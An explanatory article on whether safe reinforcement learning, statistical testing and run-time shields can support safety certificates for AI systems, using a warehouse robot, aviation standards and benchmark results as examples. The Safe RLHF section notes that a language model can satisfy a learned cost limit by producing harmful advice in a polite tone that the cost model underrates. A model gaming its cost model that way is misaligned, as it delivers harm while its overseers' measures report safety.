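# Whether safe reinforcement learning and testing can certify the safety of deployed AI systems

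## What it would mean to certify an AI system as safe

Certification is a formal decision by an authority, based on stated evidence, that a named system meets a named safety requirement for a named use. Aircraft, nuclear power stations and many medical devices must be certified before the public may rely on them. AI systems now steer vehicles, move goods and carry out long pieces of computer work with nobody checking each step, and lawmakers have begun to ask developers for comparable evidence. That evidence could come from safe reinforcement learning, which trains or restrains a system to keep it within stated safety limits, and from testing, which samples the system's behaviour to estimate how it will act in use. Engineers disagree about whether either method, or both together, can justify a certificate, partly for technical reasons and partly because people mean different things by "safe".

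### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system in training, which the field calls the agent, starts in some state (a description of its situation), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number scoring the outcome. The action also brings about a new state, and the cycle repeats. Over many rounds the training algorithm builds up a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action in each state. It looks for the policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible, usually in the form

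E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over chance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical weights the training adjusts.

The same action can have different results by chance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid. When ordered to fly north, the drone moves one cell north with probability p, but with probability 1 − p a southwest wind carries it to the north-east cell, which may contain a building. A table of states, actions, rewards and these probabilities is called a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

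Reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent an agent from causing harm. The agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose effects it does not yet know, and some of those will be harmful. Developers do subtract reward for crashes, but enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. As the same article points out, a trained agent that takes the best action it knows may still choose an unsafe one.

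Engineers use reinforcement learning to train controllers for cars, drones and factory machines, where the state consists of sensor readings and the actions are commands to motors and brakes. AI companies also use it on language models. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the reward comes when the answer is complete. That reward may come from a second model that imitates human judgements of which answers are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote runs correctly. When the model works as an agent, its output also includes commands that a computer carries out. An engineer can often define danger for a controller as a distance or a speed, but harm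 from a language model is much harder to put into a formula because it depends on what the words mean, who reads them and what happens next.

### A robot in a warehouse

A wheeled robot carries shelving across a warehouse floor where people also walk. Its state includes its position, speed and load, and the distance and direction of everyone its sensors detect. Several times a second, its policy sets the steering and how hard to accelerate or brake. The developers trained it in simulation, with a reward for each delivery, a small penalty for each second taken and a large penalty for coming close to a person. The safety requirement is that the robot must not come too close to people at speed. Everyone involved agrees on this requirement, but no authority could certify the robot against it because it doesn't specify how close, how fast, how often or in what sort of warehouse.

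John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) describes safety certification as an assurance to society at large that deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk of harm. An authority examines an argument that evidence justifies certain claims, however it organises the work. A certificate has to specify five things to make those claims definite. For the robot, they might be as follows, with invented figures.

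| What the certificate names | Entry for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| System and version | Driving policy, release 3.2, on one model of chassis with its sensors and brakes |
| Operating conditions | Single-storey warehouse, dry level concrete, adults on foot moving at up to 2 metres per second |
| Unsafe event | Robot within 1 metre of a person while travelling faster than 0.5 metres per second |
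| Tolerated failure rate | 1 unsafe event per 100,000 operating hours |
| Required confidence | 95% |

The first entry covers the chassis as well as the policy because both are needed to cause harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* argues that neither software nor a learned model can be unsafe until it interacts with the world. The release number matters because retraining produces a different policy, and evidence about the old one may not apply to it. A system that keeps learning after delivery has no fixed version. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) observes that such a system may make different choices tomorrow than it does today, so predictions in the original safety argument can become false even if nobody changes the code.

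A safety certificate applies only under its stated operating conditions. The robot's certificate does not cover wet floors or running children, so its owner needs some other way to keep the robot away from them. For a publicly released language model, the operating conditions would include anything anyone might type, so they would hardly limit what the certificate has to cover.

Bragg and Habli distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from an accident, which is the harm that follows when nobody controls the hazard well enough. In a canister of high-pressure gas, for example, the stored pressure is the hazard and a violent rupture is the accident. This distinction bears on the third entry because the robot's unsafe event is a close pass at speed, which falls short of a collision. Testers will see more close passes than collisions and so can learn about them sooner, but they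 must also assume how often a close pass ends in injury.

The tolerated rate is a choice about how much harm to accept, and engineering cannot determine it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare it to a speed limit, which reflects the residual accidents society accepts for the sake of mobility and does not make every driver below it safe. With 100 robots each working 5,000 hours a year, the rate in the table would permit an average of five close passes a year. Other industries have set such rates. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. Levy and Perl find no such figure in the European Union's AI Act, in the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, or in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

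Confidence, the last entry, describes the testing method. At 95% confidence, the method would give a correct upper limit on the failure rate in at least 95% of repeated uses. This does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% chance of being good enough. Industries require different confidence levels. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, describes 95% and 99% as widely used levels and adds that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components.

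### The aviation model

People who want certificates for AI usually point to civil aviation, where the best-known target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That target comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which ties the tolerated rate of a failure to the severity of its outcome. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, may occur about once in 10 million. A "catastrophic" one, which means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must stay at or below about one in a billion.

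The one-in-a-billion target dates from the 1960s, when the British aviation authority, working on certifying Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so it set a ceiling of one per 10 million hours for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, and 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 gives 10⁻⁹. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately and rests partly on two round-number assumptions. The FAA keeps it because aircraft built under it and the rest of the guidance have proved acceptably safe in service.

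Engineers calculate such a rate from the failure rates of parts rather than demonstrating it by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. If each of two independent pumps has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both pumps, so the FAA asks for separate studies of whether failures are independent. It also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, almost regardless of how improbable that failure is. It warns that a low enough calculated rate is not sufficient where experience indicates that the failure can happen.

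This calculation does not work for software, which fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code rather than wearing out at a measurable rate as a pump does. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of complex functions may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It therefore accepts evidence about how carefully the developers worked. The usual framework is DO-178C, a standard that the body RTCA published in 2011 with a European equivalent, ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. The standard sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence needed to show that they have been met. Its requirements are stricter for software whose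 failure would have worse consequences. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, software whose failure could be catastrophic has to satisfy 71 objectives, 33 of them with independent checking. When developers change approved software, they must analyse what the change affects and repeat the verification it requires.

None of this yields a failure rate for the software. DO-178C gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability from development data because those available "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", in a passage quoted by *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The aircraft has a numerical target, but its software is approved on the basis of disciplined work, and the link between the two is largely inferred. Evidence for the absence of faults might give certification a quantifiable basis, but *Evaluating the Assessment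 of S/W Fault-Freeness*, by Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, treats this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The safety record is nevertheless very good. Levy and Perl report no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard, although this depends on how one defines a software failure. When a Lufthansa A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software did what the requirements specified, but the requirements did not suit that landing. Levy and Perl take aviation as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable numerical thresholds, which is fair for the pumps but overstates the case for the software. AI developers also cannot simply adopt aviation's process for certifying software, because it relies on people reading source code and following its logic. In a neural network, the behaviour that matters is spread across learned weights that nobody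 can read in that way.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose testers run the robot for 2,000 hours among warehouse staff and never record it passing close to anyone at speed. This result tends to lead to four different claims, often in the same press release.

The robot could be less safe than the certificate requires even though the testers saw no failure in 2,000 hours. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, a robot that averages one unsafe event per 10,000 hours, ten times the rate the certificate allows, would still have about an 82% chance of completing 2,000 hours without one.

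Whether a robot passes its tests depends on both its record and a pass mark that somebody chose. A robot with several failures can pass if the mark is lenient, and one with no failures can still fall short if the rules require more hours than it has run.

A certificate has to predict that the robot will rarely fail in use. This requires a number for "rarely", a confidence level, and grounds for thinking that use will resemble the tests. Even after an honest trial, conditions can change so that use no longer resembles the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has completed a million test miles without incident. If human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate from those miles may no longer hold. Warehouse staff who learn that the robot always gives way may likewise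 start stepping in front of it.

Showing that the robot cannot fail requires a mathematical proof, which applies only to a description of the world. An engineer might prove that the robot never breaks its distance rule provided that people move at no more than 2 metres per second, the sensors detect everyone, and the brakes perform to specification. The proof would not cover someone who runs for the door. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes absolute guarantees, which hold whatever the modelled surroundings do, from probabilistic ones, which keep the risk below a threshold over a set number of steps. It acknowledges that absolute guarantees may be unrealistic in many real settings. For example, a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically.

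### Who thinks a certificate is possible

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks the unsafe ones. Researchers on shielding hold that safety guarantees are achievable wherever engineers can model the danger, even if nobody understands the policy that chooses the actions. Levy and Perl propose a scheme that doesn't require looking inside the system at all. An authority first sets the tolerated failure rate and the range of inputs, and statistical tests are then used to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate. The system is certified only if that bound is no higher than the tolerated rate, and it must be retested after any material update.

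Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can support modest claims, but they consider tests alone insufficient for highly capable or safety-critical AI. For these systems, they ask for a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets a formal safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of its environment.

Others doubt that evidence gathered before release can be enough. Kalra and Paddock doubt that test driving can provide enough evidence, at least about deaths and injuries, and they expect some uncertainty to remain even with better methods. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations, the structured tests that developers run on AI models, can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but that a model's failure to display one is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Their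 conclusion conflicts less with Levy and Perl's than it seems to, because they consider different kinds of system. Levy and Perl's worked example is an automatic braking system with three failure modes listed in advance (glare, a damaged lens and sensor noise), while Barnett and Thiergart have in mind general-purpose models whose dangerous abilities nobody has yet managed to list.

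## Guarantees from safe reinforcement learning during training

Developers who use a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour have to guess how large it should be. If the penalty is too small, faster deliveries will outweigh it, and if it is too large, the warehouse robot may learn to stand still. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both outcomes for a simulated four-legged robot trained to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot was outside the safe zone far too often, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Safe reinforcement learning lets developers set a limit on unsafe behaviour directly, and the training algorithm looks for a policy that respects it.

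### The constrained Markov decision process

The limit usually takes the form of a constrained Markov decision process, which gives each step a safety cost c as well as a reward r. For the robot, c might be 1 for each close pass at speed and 0 otherwise. The developers also set a budget d, and the algorithm searches for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d.

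As before, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ gives later steps less weight. J stands for the expected reward on the left, and J_C for the expected cost on the right. A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget.

If there are few states and the probabilities are known, a standard technique called linear programming finds the best policy exactly. A robot with continuous sensor readings has far too many states for that, and nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the algorithm has to estimate J and J_C from trial runs. The main methods differ in how they use these estimates.

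### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method turns the constraint back into a penalty but lets the size of the penalty change during training. It maximises J − λ(J_C − d), where λ is the penalty weight, and it alternates between two steps. First it improves the policy a little with λ held fixed. Then it measures the policy's cost and updates the weight by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

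where α sets how fast the weight reacts. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls when there is budget to spare.

Suppose each delivery earns the robot 1 point, the budget is 0.1 close passes per shift, α is 10 and λ starts at 0. If the first policy averages 0.5 close passes, λ rises to 4, so the penalty for a close pass cancels the points from four deliveries. If the next policy averages 0.3, λ rises to 6. Once the average drops to 0.05, λ falls to 5.5 and the robot can take slightly more risk.

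The weight rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit, so the correction always comes late. In a comparison by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained this way kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run. Its safety cost then jumped, because running required a larger penalty than the method had built up. Starting the weight at 1,000 kept simpler simulated agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. The theory behind such methods guarantees a policy within the limit only once training has converged, not during training.

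### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy and uses the results to predict how changes in behaviour would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within d and the new policy inside a "trust region". Within this region, the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by no more than a set average amount, δ. If the current policy is over budget and no permitted change would bring it back within budget, the algorithm takes a step that lowers the cost, regardless of the reward.

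The trust region is needed because the predictions come from states that the old policy visited. A policy that behaves differently will reach different states, where the predictions may be wrong. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the damage one update can do:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing the action with the new policy instead of the old one.

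The guarantee is loose. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the overshoot term about 5,600 times ε. If each step's cost is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.995), or 200. With a budget of 10, the bound exceeds this maximum once ε passes about 0.034, and so no longer restricts the total cost.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly, using true averages. In practice, the algorithm uses a linear approximation of the cost and estimates everything from samples, so the bound does not strictly apply to the program people run. A more cautious update would keep every policy within the cost limit if the first one was, but its steps would probably be too small to be useful.

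The practical algorithm did much better in simulation than its bound would suggest. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest tasks and approximately there in the others. An assessor could reasonably give these results weight as test evidence rather than as proof, since the theorem does little to explain them.

### Why a limit on average cost is a weak guarantee

If the constraint is an average of at most 0.1 close passes per shift, a robot that makes one close pass every ten shifts meets it. A robot that completes 999 shifts without a close pass and then makes 100 in a single shift, perhaps because someone rearranged the shelving, also meets it, because its average is the same.

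Limiting the average cost can also limit the probability of a violation. If each close pass adds 1 to the cost and later ones count in full, a budget of 0.1 per shift means that at most one shift in ten can contain a close pass, because a larger share would push the average above 0.1 (a case of Markov's inequality). This argument works only for budgets below 1, but researchers commonly test their methods with a budget of 25 per episode (one complete run of a task). A policy can meet that budget and still break the rule in every episode.

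Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ at 0.995, a violation 1,000 steps into a run counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. A robot that makes five decisions a second reaches that point in under four minutes, so later violations would barely count towards a constraint measured from the start of its shift. Some definitions avoid this by requiring the budget to hold from every state, which is harder to check.

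The budget could in principle be as strict as a certificate. The robot's hypothetical certificate tolerated one unsafe event per 100,000 hours, or 0.00008 per eight-hour shift. But if an algorithm simulated 1,000 shifts before each update, it would record no violations about 45% of the time even for a policy with ten times that rate. It would then have no signal to correct the policy and would lower the penalty weight.

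### What benchmark experiments found

Researchers compare these methods on shared sets of simulated tasks. OpenAI introduced Safety Gym in 2019, with navigation tasks in which simple robots had to avoid hazards. A 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, added tasks in which robots must move quickly without breaking a speed limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a much faster suite in *CRAX*. They trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods, and one that ignores safety, on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. They repeated each training run ten times and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25.

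| Method | Treatment of safety cost | Tasks within budget | Best reward within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian with a more responsive weight | 79% | 1 of 24 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 25% | 1 of 24 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 of 24 |
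| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost within a trust region | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 of 24 |

The plain Lagrangian method stayed within budget on 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, while ordinary training did so on only three. But the Lagrangian method seldom earned the highest reward, and the methods that did exceeded the budget more often. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered the Lagrangian method's reward more than loosening the budget to 35 raised it. Even a budget of 15 is far looser than a certificate would require.

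Final scores leave out what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues examined four of the methods on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to stay below a speed limit. All four ended within budget, but three had exceeded it during training, and the fourth had barely learned to move. One of the three, P3O, exceeded the budget by an average of more than 100% across training. On two navigation tasks, every method broke the limit noticeably, because an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Such violations are harmless in a simulator, but they would matter for a robot that keeps learning while it works among warehouse staff.

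*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that most of the algorithms it compared struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the limit. *CSPO* (2026) counts how often the cost exceeds its limit after the first 30% of training, and reports smaller swings and faster recovery for its own method than for Lagrangian ones. The choice of algorithm also matters outside robotics. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found that on an operations task with inventory limits, several methods, including constrained policy optimisation, quickly reached minimal violations, while one Lagrangian method had the highest violation rate throughout.

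Results look worse when researchers count safe episodes instead of averaging costs. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, measured the probability that a trained policy stayed safe on ten control tasks. Constrained policy optimisation scored between 0.90 and 1.00, with 1.00 on two tasks. A Lagrangian method of the same type as the one that did best in CRAX scored zero on four tasks. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so they do not contradict each other, but a method that does very well under an average cost budget of 25 can fail completely when a single violation counts as failure. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports safety probability alongside average cost and flags methods whose safety probability is below 50%.

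CRAX also gives two reasons for caution about benchmark scores. On two tasks, three training runs gave similar results by chance, which made the estimate look precise, but 17 further runs contradicted it. When agents worked from camera images instead of a list of measurements, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and still did not reliably stay within budget.

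### Carrying a guarantee from one policy to another

A different line of research puts a limit on the probability that a run breaks a safety rule, which is closer to what a certificate needs. One such method, by Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, starts from a base policy that is already fairly safe. The developers run it many times and calculate an upper bound, ε_base, on its chance of violating the rule in one run. They then train a faster or more productive policy that may differ from it only to a limited degree. In every state, the new policy may make no action more than α times as likely as the base policy does. Over a run of at most T steps, its chance of a violation is then at most

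ε_task = ε_base × α^T.

The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the world responds as it does. The new policy changes only the action probabilities, each by a factor of at most α, so every run, including every unsafe one, is at most α^T times as likely as before. This bound requires no knowledge of how the world works and is available before the new policy takes its first step.

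The theorem assumes that starting states and the world's responses follow the same probabilities under the base policy and the new policy, and that runs have a fixed maximum length. The limit on action probabilities must hold in every state, so the algorithm corrects the new policy at each step before it acts. This correction assumes that both policies draw actions from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. The estimate for the base policy comes from independent test runs and holds at a stated confidence level.

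The exponent T is the main weakness. In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in time while avoiding a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an ε_base of 0.009, and the researchers kept T down to 21 by making the robot decide less often and by shortening the runs. At α = 1.12, the average time to the goal was 2.1% shorter, but the bound had grown to about 0.1. At an α of about 1.25, the bound reached 1 and was uninformative. The robot was far safer than these bounds suggested, since 1,000 test runs supported a bound of about 0.025 over the same range of α. A warehouse robot that makes five decisions a second takes 18,000 steps in an hour, and over that many steps an α of 1.001 would multiply the bound by about 65 million.

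### Probably approximately safe training

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use test runs to decide what the policy should practise next. After ordinary training, they sample runs and label each one safe or unsafe. They then fit a strict and a lenient boundary around the states from which the policy appears to behave safely, and treat the states between the two as uncertain. In a second phase of training, the robot starts from positions likely to lead into that uncertain region, and afterwards the researchers fit the boundaries again. In the title, "approximately" means that some chance of violation, ε, remains, and "probably" means that the statement about ε has a confidence of 1 − δ.

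The statistics come from an existing theorem about optimisation with sampled constraints. If k of N sampled runs break the rule and the boundary has m adjustable parameters, the smallest ε that the data support is

(1/N) × [k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))].

More violations or a more flexible boundary raise the figure, and more runs lower it.

With 1,000 runs and δ set at 0.001, the second phase narrowed the range from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18 for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15 for a cart balancing a pole. This was progress on those tasks, but at the upper end of the new ranges, the policies could still break their rules in roughly one run in six.

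Prashant and Easwaran assume that every starting state is safe and that the strict region lies inside the lenient one. They also assume that the runs sampled in training are representative of runs in deployment, and call this "a trivial assumption". The mathematics depends on this last assumption, but it may be the hardest of the three to justify for a certificate. A robot tested with staff who keep to marked lanes will meet different situations in a warehouse where staff don't.

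### Certified selection of training data

Some developers cannot let a robot learn by trial and error. They can instead use offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded runs. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) investigate whether those recordings can be certified before any policy is trained. Their method needs a way to judge which of two short clips looks safer, and a yes-or-no label for each of 200 complete runs indicating whether it exceeded its cost budget.

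1. A neural network learns from the clip comparisons to score how safe a recorded run is.
2. The procedure considers keeping only the runs that score above some threshold, starting with a strict threshold and moving to looser ones.
3. At each threshold, a statistical test uses the 200 judgements to check whether more than 25% of the selected runs could be unsafe. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails the test and certifies the last one that passed.
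4. A policy learns to imitate the selected runs. If even the strictest threshold fails, the procedure refuses to certify and falls back on a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The method certified 4 of 15 benchmark tasks, and none when Haroon and Fleming lowered the tolerated unsafe share to 5%, though 12 of the 15 policies kept their average cost within budget. Individual episodes can still exceed the budget when the average does not. Pooling test episodes from all 15 tasks, the researchers estimated the chance of an episode exceeding its budget at 0.224, compared with 0.627 for imitating all the recorded runs and 0.243 for imitating only the runs known to be within budget.

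The theorem applies to the selected runs, not to the behaviour of the policy trained on them. It assumes that the 200 runs are a uniform random sample of the recordings, that the judgements are correct, and that the scores and candidate thresholds are fixed before sampling. In the experiments, the judgements came from the benchmark's own cost function, so they were not subject to human error. On one swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well within the 25% limit, yet the policy that imitated them averaged a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. A policy trained by imitation makes small errors that lead it into situations the recordings never covered.

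The procedure has at most a 10% chance of issuing a wrong certificate, counted over all attempts, including those that end in refusal. On one task, it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of simulated attempts, and every one of those certificates was wrong. This is consistent with the 10% limit, but it would not reassure a regulator, who sees only the certificates that developers obtain. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting each certificate together with how often the procedure issues one.

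### Safe RLHF and learned costs

In all these experiments a program could calculate the cost from positions, speeds or contacts, but no such formula exists for harmful text. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023, applies the constrained approach to language models by learning the cost from human judgements. Raters compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. One network, the reward model, learns to predict the helpfulness judgements, and another, the cost model, learns to predict the harm judgements. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative scores. The safe-or-unsafe marks set the zero point, which the comparisons can't do because adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A Lagrangian method then trains the language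 model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit.

Because the two judgements are separate, raters do not have to decide how much helpfulness a given harm is worth, and the penalty weight adjusts automatically during training. But the constraint limits the cost model's average score, which is only an estimate of harm. If the cost model gives a low score to dangerous advice in a polite tone, the language model can produce that advice and still satisfy the constraint. Training makes this more likely because it rewards any answer that scores well on both models, including answers scored well by mistake. Training also moves the language model away from the kinds of answers that raters judged and the cost model learned from.

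When costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset harmful ones, a problem the robot's budget did not have. Suppose 900 harmless answers score −1 each and 100 harmful ones score +8 each. The average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though a tenth of the answers are harmful. Markov's inequality no longer applies because it requires nonnegative costs. The average also covers only the prompts used in training, so experiments are needed to test whether the resulting behavior carries over to other prompts.

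### The case for weak guarantees

Researchers in the field mostly accept these limits. Goodall and Belardinelli call constraints on expected cost unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses, but say such methods can improve average safety. Tomilin and colleagues argue that unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors sometimes make perfect safety impossible for self-driving cars, so the aim is to reduce unsafe behaviour as far as possible. The results are good by that standard. Cutting the share of over-budget episodes from 63% to 22% would prevent a lot of harm, although no authority would certify a robot that went over budget in 22% of episodes.

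Their other reply is that training need not provide the whole guarantee. For example, certified data can improve a separate learning method. Haroon and Fleming retrained a method that had exceeded its budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks. After retraining on their certified selections from four tasks, all 36 runs stayed within budget. Developers can also add a safety filter, such as a shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, while matching or beating the performance of constrained methods.

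The better trained the policy is, the less reliable the filter needs to be. If the warehouse robot's policy proposes an unsafe action once every 10 hours, the filter can miss at most one in 10,000 of them to meet the certificate's rate of one unsafe event per 100,000 hours. If better training reduces the proposals to one every 1,000 hours, the filter can miss one in 100. As with the aircraft's two pumps, this calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. A sensor that cannot detect a crouching worker would cause the policy and the filter to fail at the same time.

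## Safety filters that block unsafe actions at run time

If a filter caught every unsafe action, the system would be safe no matter how bad its policy was, so an authority could certify the filter and ignore the neural network behind it. Goodall and Belardinelli say their shield certifies safety without assumptions about the structure of the learned policy. Their proof supports this claim, but it relies on other assumptions, mainly a correct model of the surroundings and accurate sensors.

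### How to build a shield

Engineers compute a shield in advance from a safety specification and a model of the surroundings. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the method for a world with a finite number of states, such as the delivery drone's grid. The model can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address, which makes it much smaller. For an absolute guarantee, the model assumes that whichever direction the drone picks, the wind will produce the worst possible result. The algorithm starts from the harmful states and works backwards.

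1. Mark every state that breaks the specification, such as a cell containing a building.
2. Mark every state in which the wind can force the drone into a marked state, whichever action the drone takes.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The unmarked states are safe. In each one, the drone has at least one action that leads to another safe state whatever the wind does, so it can avoid buildings indefinitely. The shield allows only those actions. A cell next to a building may be marked even though a drone there has not hit anything, because the wind could blow the drone into the wall whichever action it takes.

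The same reasoning applies to the warehouse robot. Suppose it has to stop before it reaches a person who is standing still. At a speed of v, it travels 0.2v metres during the 0.2 seconds before its brakes act, and then v²/(2 × 2) metres while braking at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is therefore 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres at 2 m/s, and 0.45 metres at 1 m/s. A state is safe if the gap to the person is at least the stopping distance. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.2 metres away, it has not touched the person yet, but no command can prevent a collision.

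Under the stricter rule in its certificate, the robot must slow to 0.5 m/s before it comes within 1 metre of anyone. It would have to start braking about 2.3 metres from someone standing still and about 4.2 metres from someone walking towards it at 2 m/s.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies filters by how they handle unsafe actions. Suppose a robot's policy would otherwise speed up, but the only safe commands are to brake at 1 m/s² or harder. Action masking removes the unsafe commands before the policy chooses. Action replacement lets the policy choose first, then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe command that need not resemble it, such as full braking or a random pick from the safe commands. Action projection replaces an unsafe choice with the closest safe command, which here is braking at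 exactly 1 m/s².

Masking requires the filter to find every safe action at each step, which is easy when there are only a few possible actions but hard when the action can be any number in a range. Replacement needs only one safe action, so it suits systems that have little time to compute. Projection changes the policy's choice least, but it tends to keep the system at the edge of the safe region. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, this often left very few safe actions at the next step, and small rounding errors could leave the filter with no solution.

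### Filters for continuous motion

A robot has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so engineers describe its safe region with a function instead of a list. A control barrier function, h, gives every state s a number that is zero or more inside the safe region and negative outside it. If the state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a, where a is the action, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

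∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes when the system takes action a. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, the system is far from danger and may approach it quickly. As h shrinks, the system must approach more slowly, and at the boundary h may not decrease, so the system never crosses the boundary.

If we ignore the brake delay, h for the robot could be the gap minus the braking distance, g − v²/4. If α(h) is h, the condition becomes a ≤ 2h/v − 2. At 2 m/s with a gap of 3 metres, the acceleration limit is 0, so the robot may hold its speed but not increase it. At 2 metres it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at 1 metre it must brake at its full 2 m/s².

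A computer can find the nearest permitted action quickly when the action enters the equations in this simple way. Finding h is harder, especially when obstacles move.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe region, so an engineer doesn't have to propose one. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to avoid danger and disturbances push the system towards it. For every starting state, the method calculates how close the system would come to danger if both sides played perfectly. A state is safe if the system would never reach danger under those conditions. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that this method gives the largest possible safe region, while a barrier function may cover only part of it.

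The usual way to solve the game is to store a value at each point of a grid that covers every combination of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues report that the method becomes infeasible beyond four variables. The robot's speed and the position and velocity of one person on a flat floor already make five. Other methods track sets of reachable states as simple geometric shapes. The computation they need grows much more slowly with the number of variables, but they cannot represent safe regions of every shape.

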